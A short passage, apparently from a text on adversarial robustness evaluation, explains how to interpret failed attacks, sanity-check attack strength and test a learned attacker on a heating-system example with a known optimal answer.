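A successful attack establishes how much damage it did, apart from sampling error, and anyone can repeat it. If an attack fails, the victim may be robust, or the search may have missed a harmful pattern of interference because it started in a flat region, relied on an inaccurate network or never reached the states where the victim is weak.

A well-optimised attack should do at least as much damage as random perturbations of the same size, and raising the limit ε should never reduce the damage, because every smaller perturbation remains available. If an attack fails either check by more than chance can explain, the search has failed, and its result is little evidence of how robust the victim is. Running several different attacks, each with many restarts, gives a better estimate of the worst-case damage than running one, provided that the tester reports the most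 damaging result and not the average.

A tester can also try the learning method on a problem with a known answer. In the heating example with L = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the optimal long-run attack makes the system keep an average of 73 per cent of each deviation, instead of 50 per cent. An adversary that plans only one step ahead makes it keep 62.5 per cent. If a learned attacker settles near 62.5 per cent, it is not planning further than one step ahead, and its failure against a more complicated victim would be weak evidence that the victim is robust.
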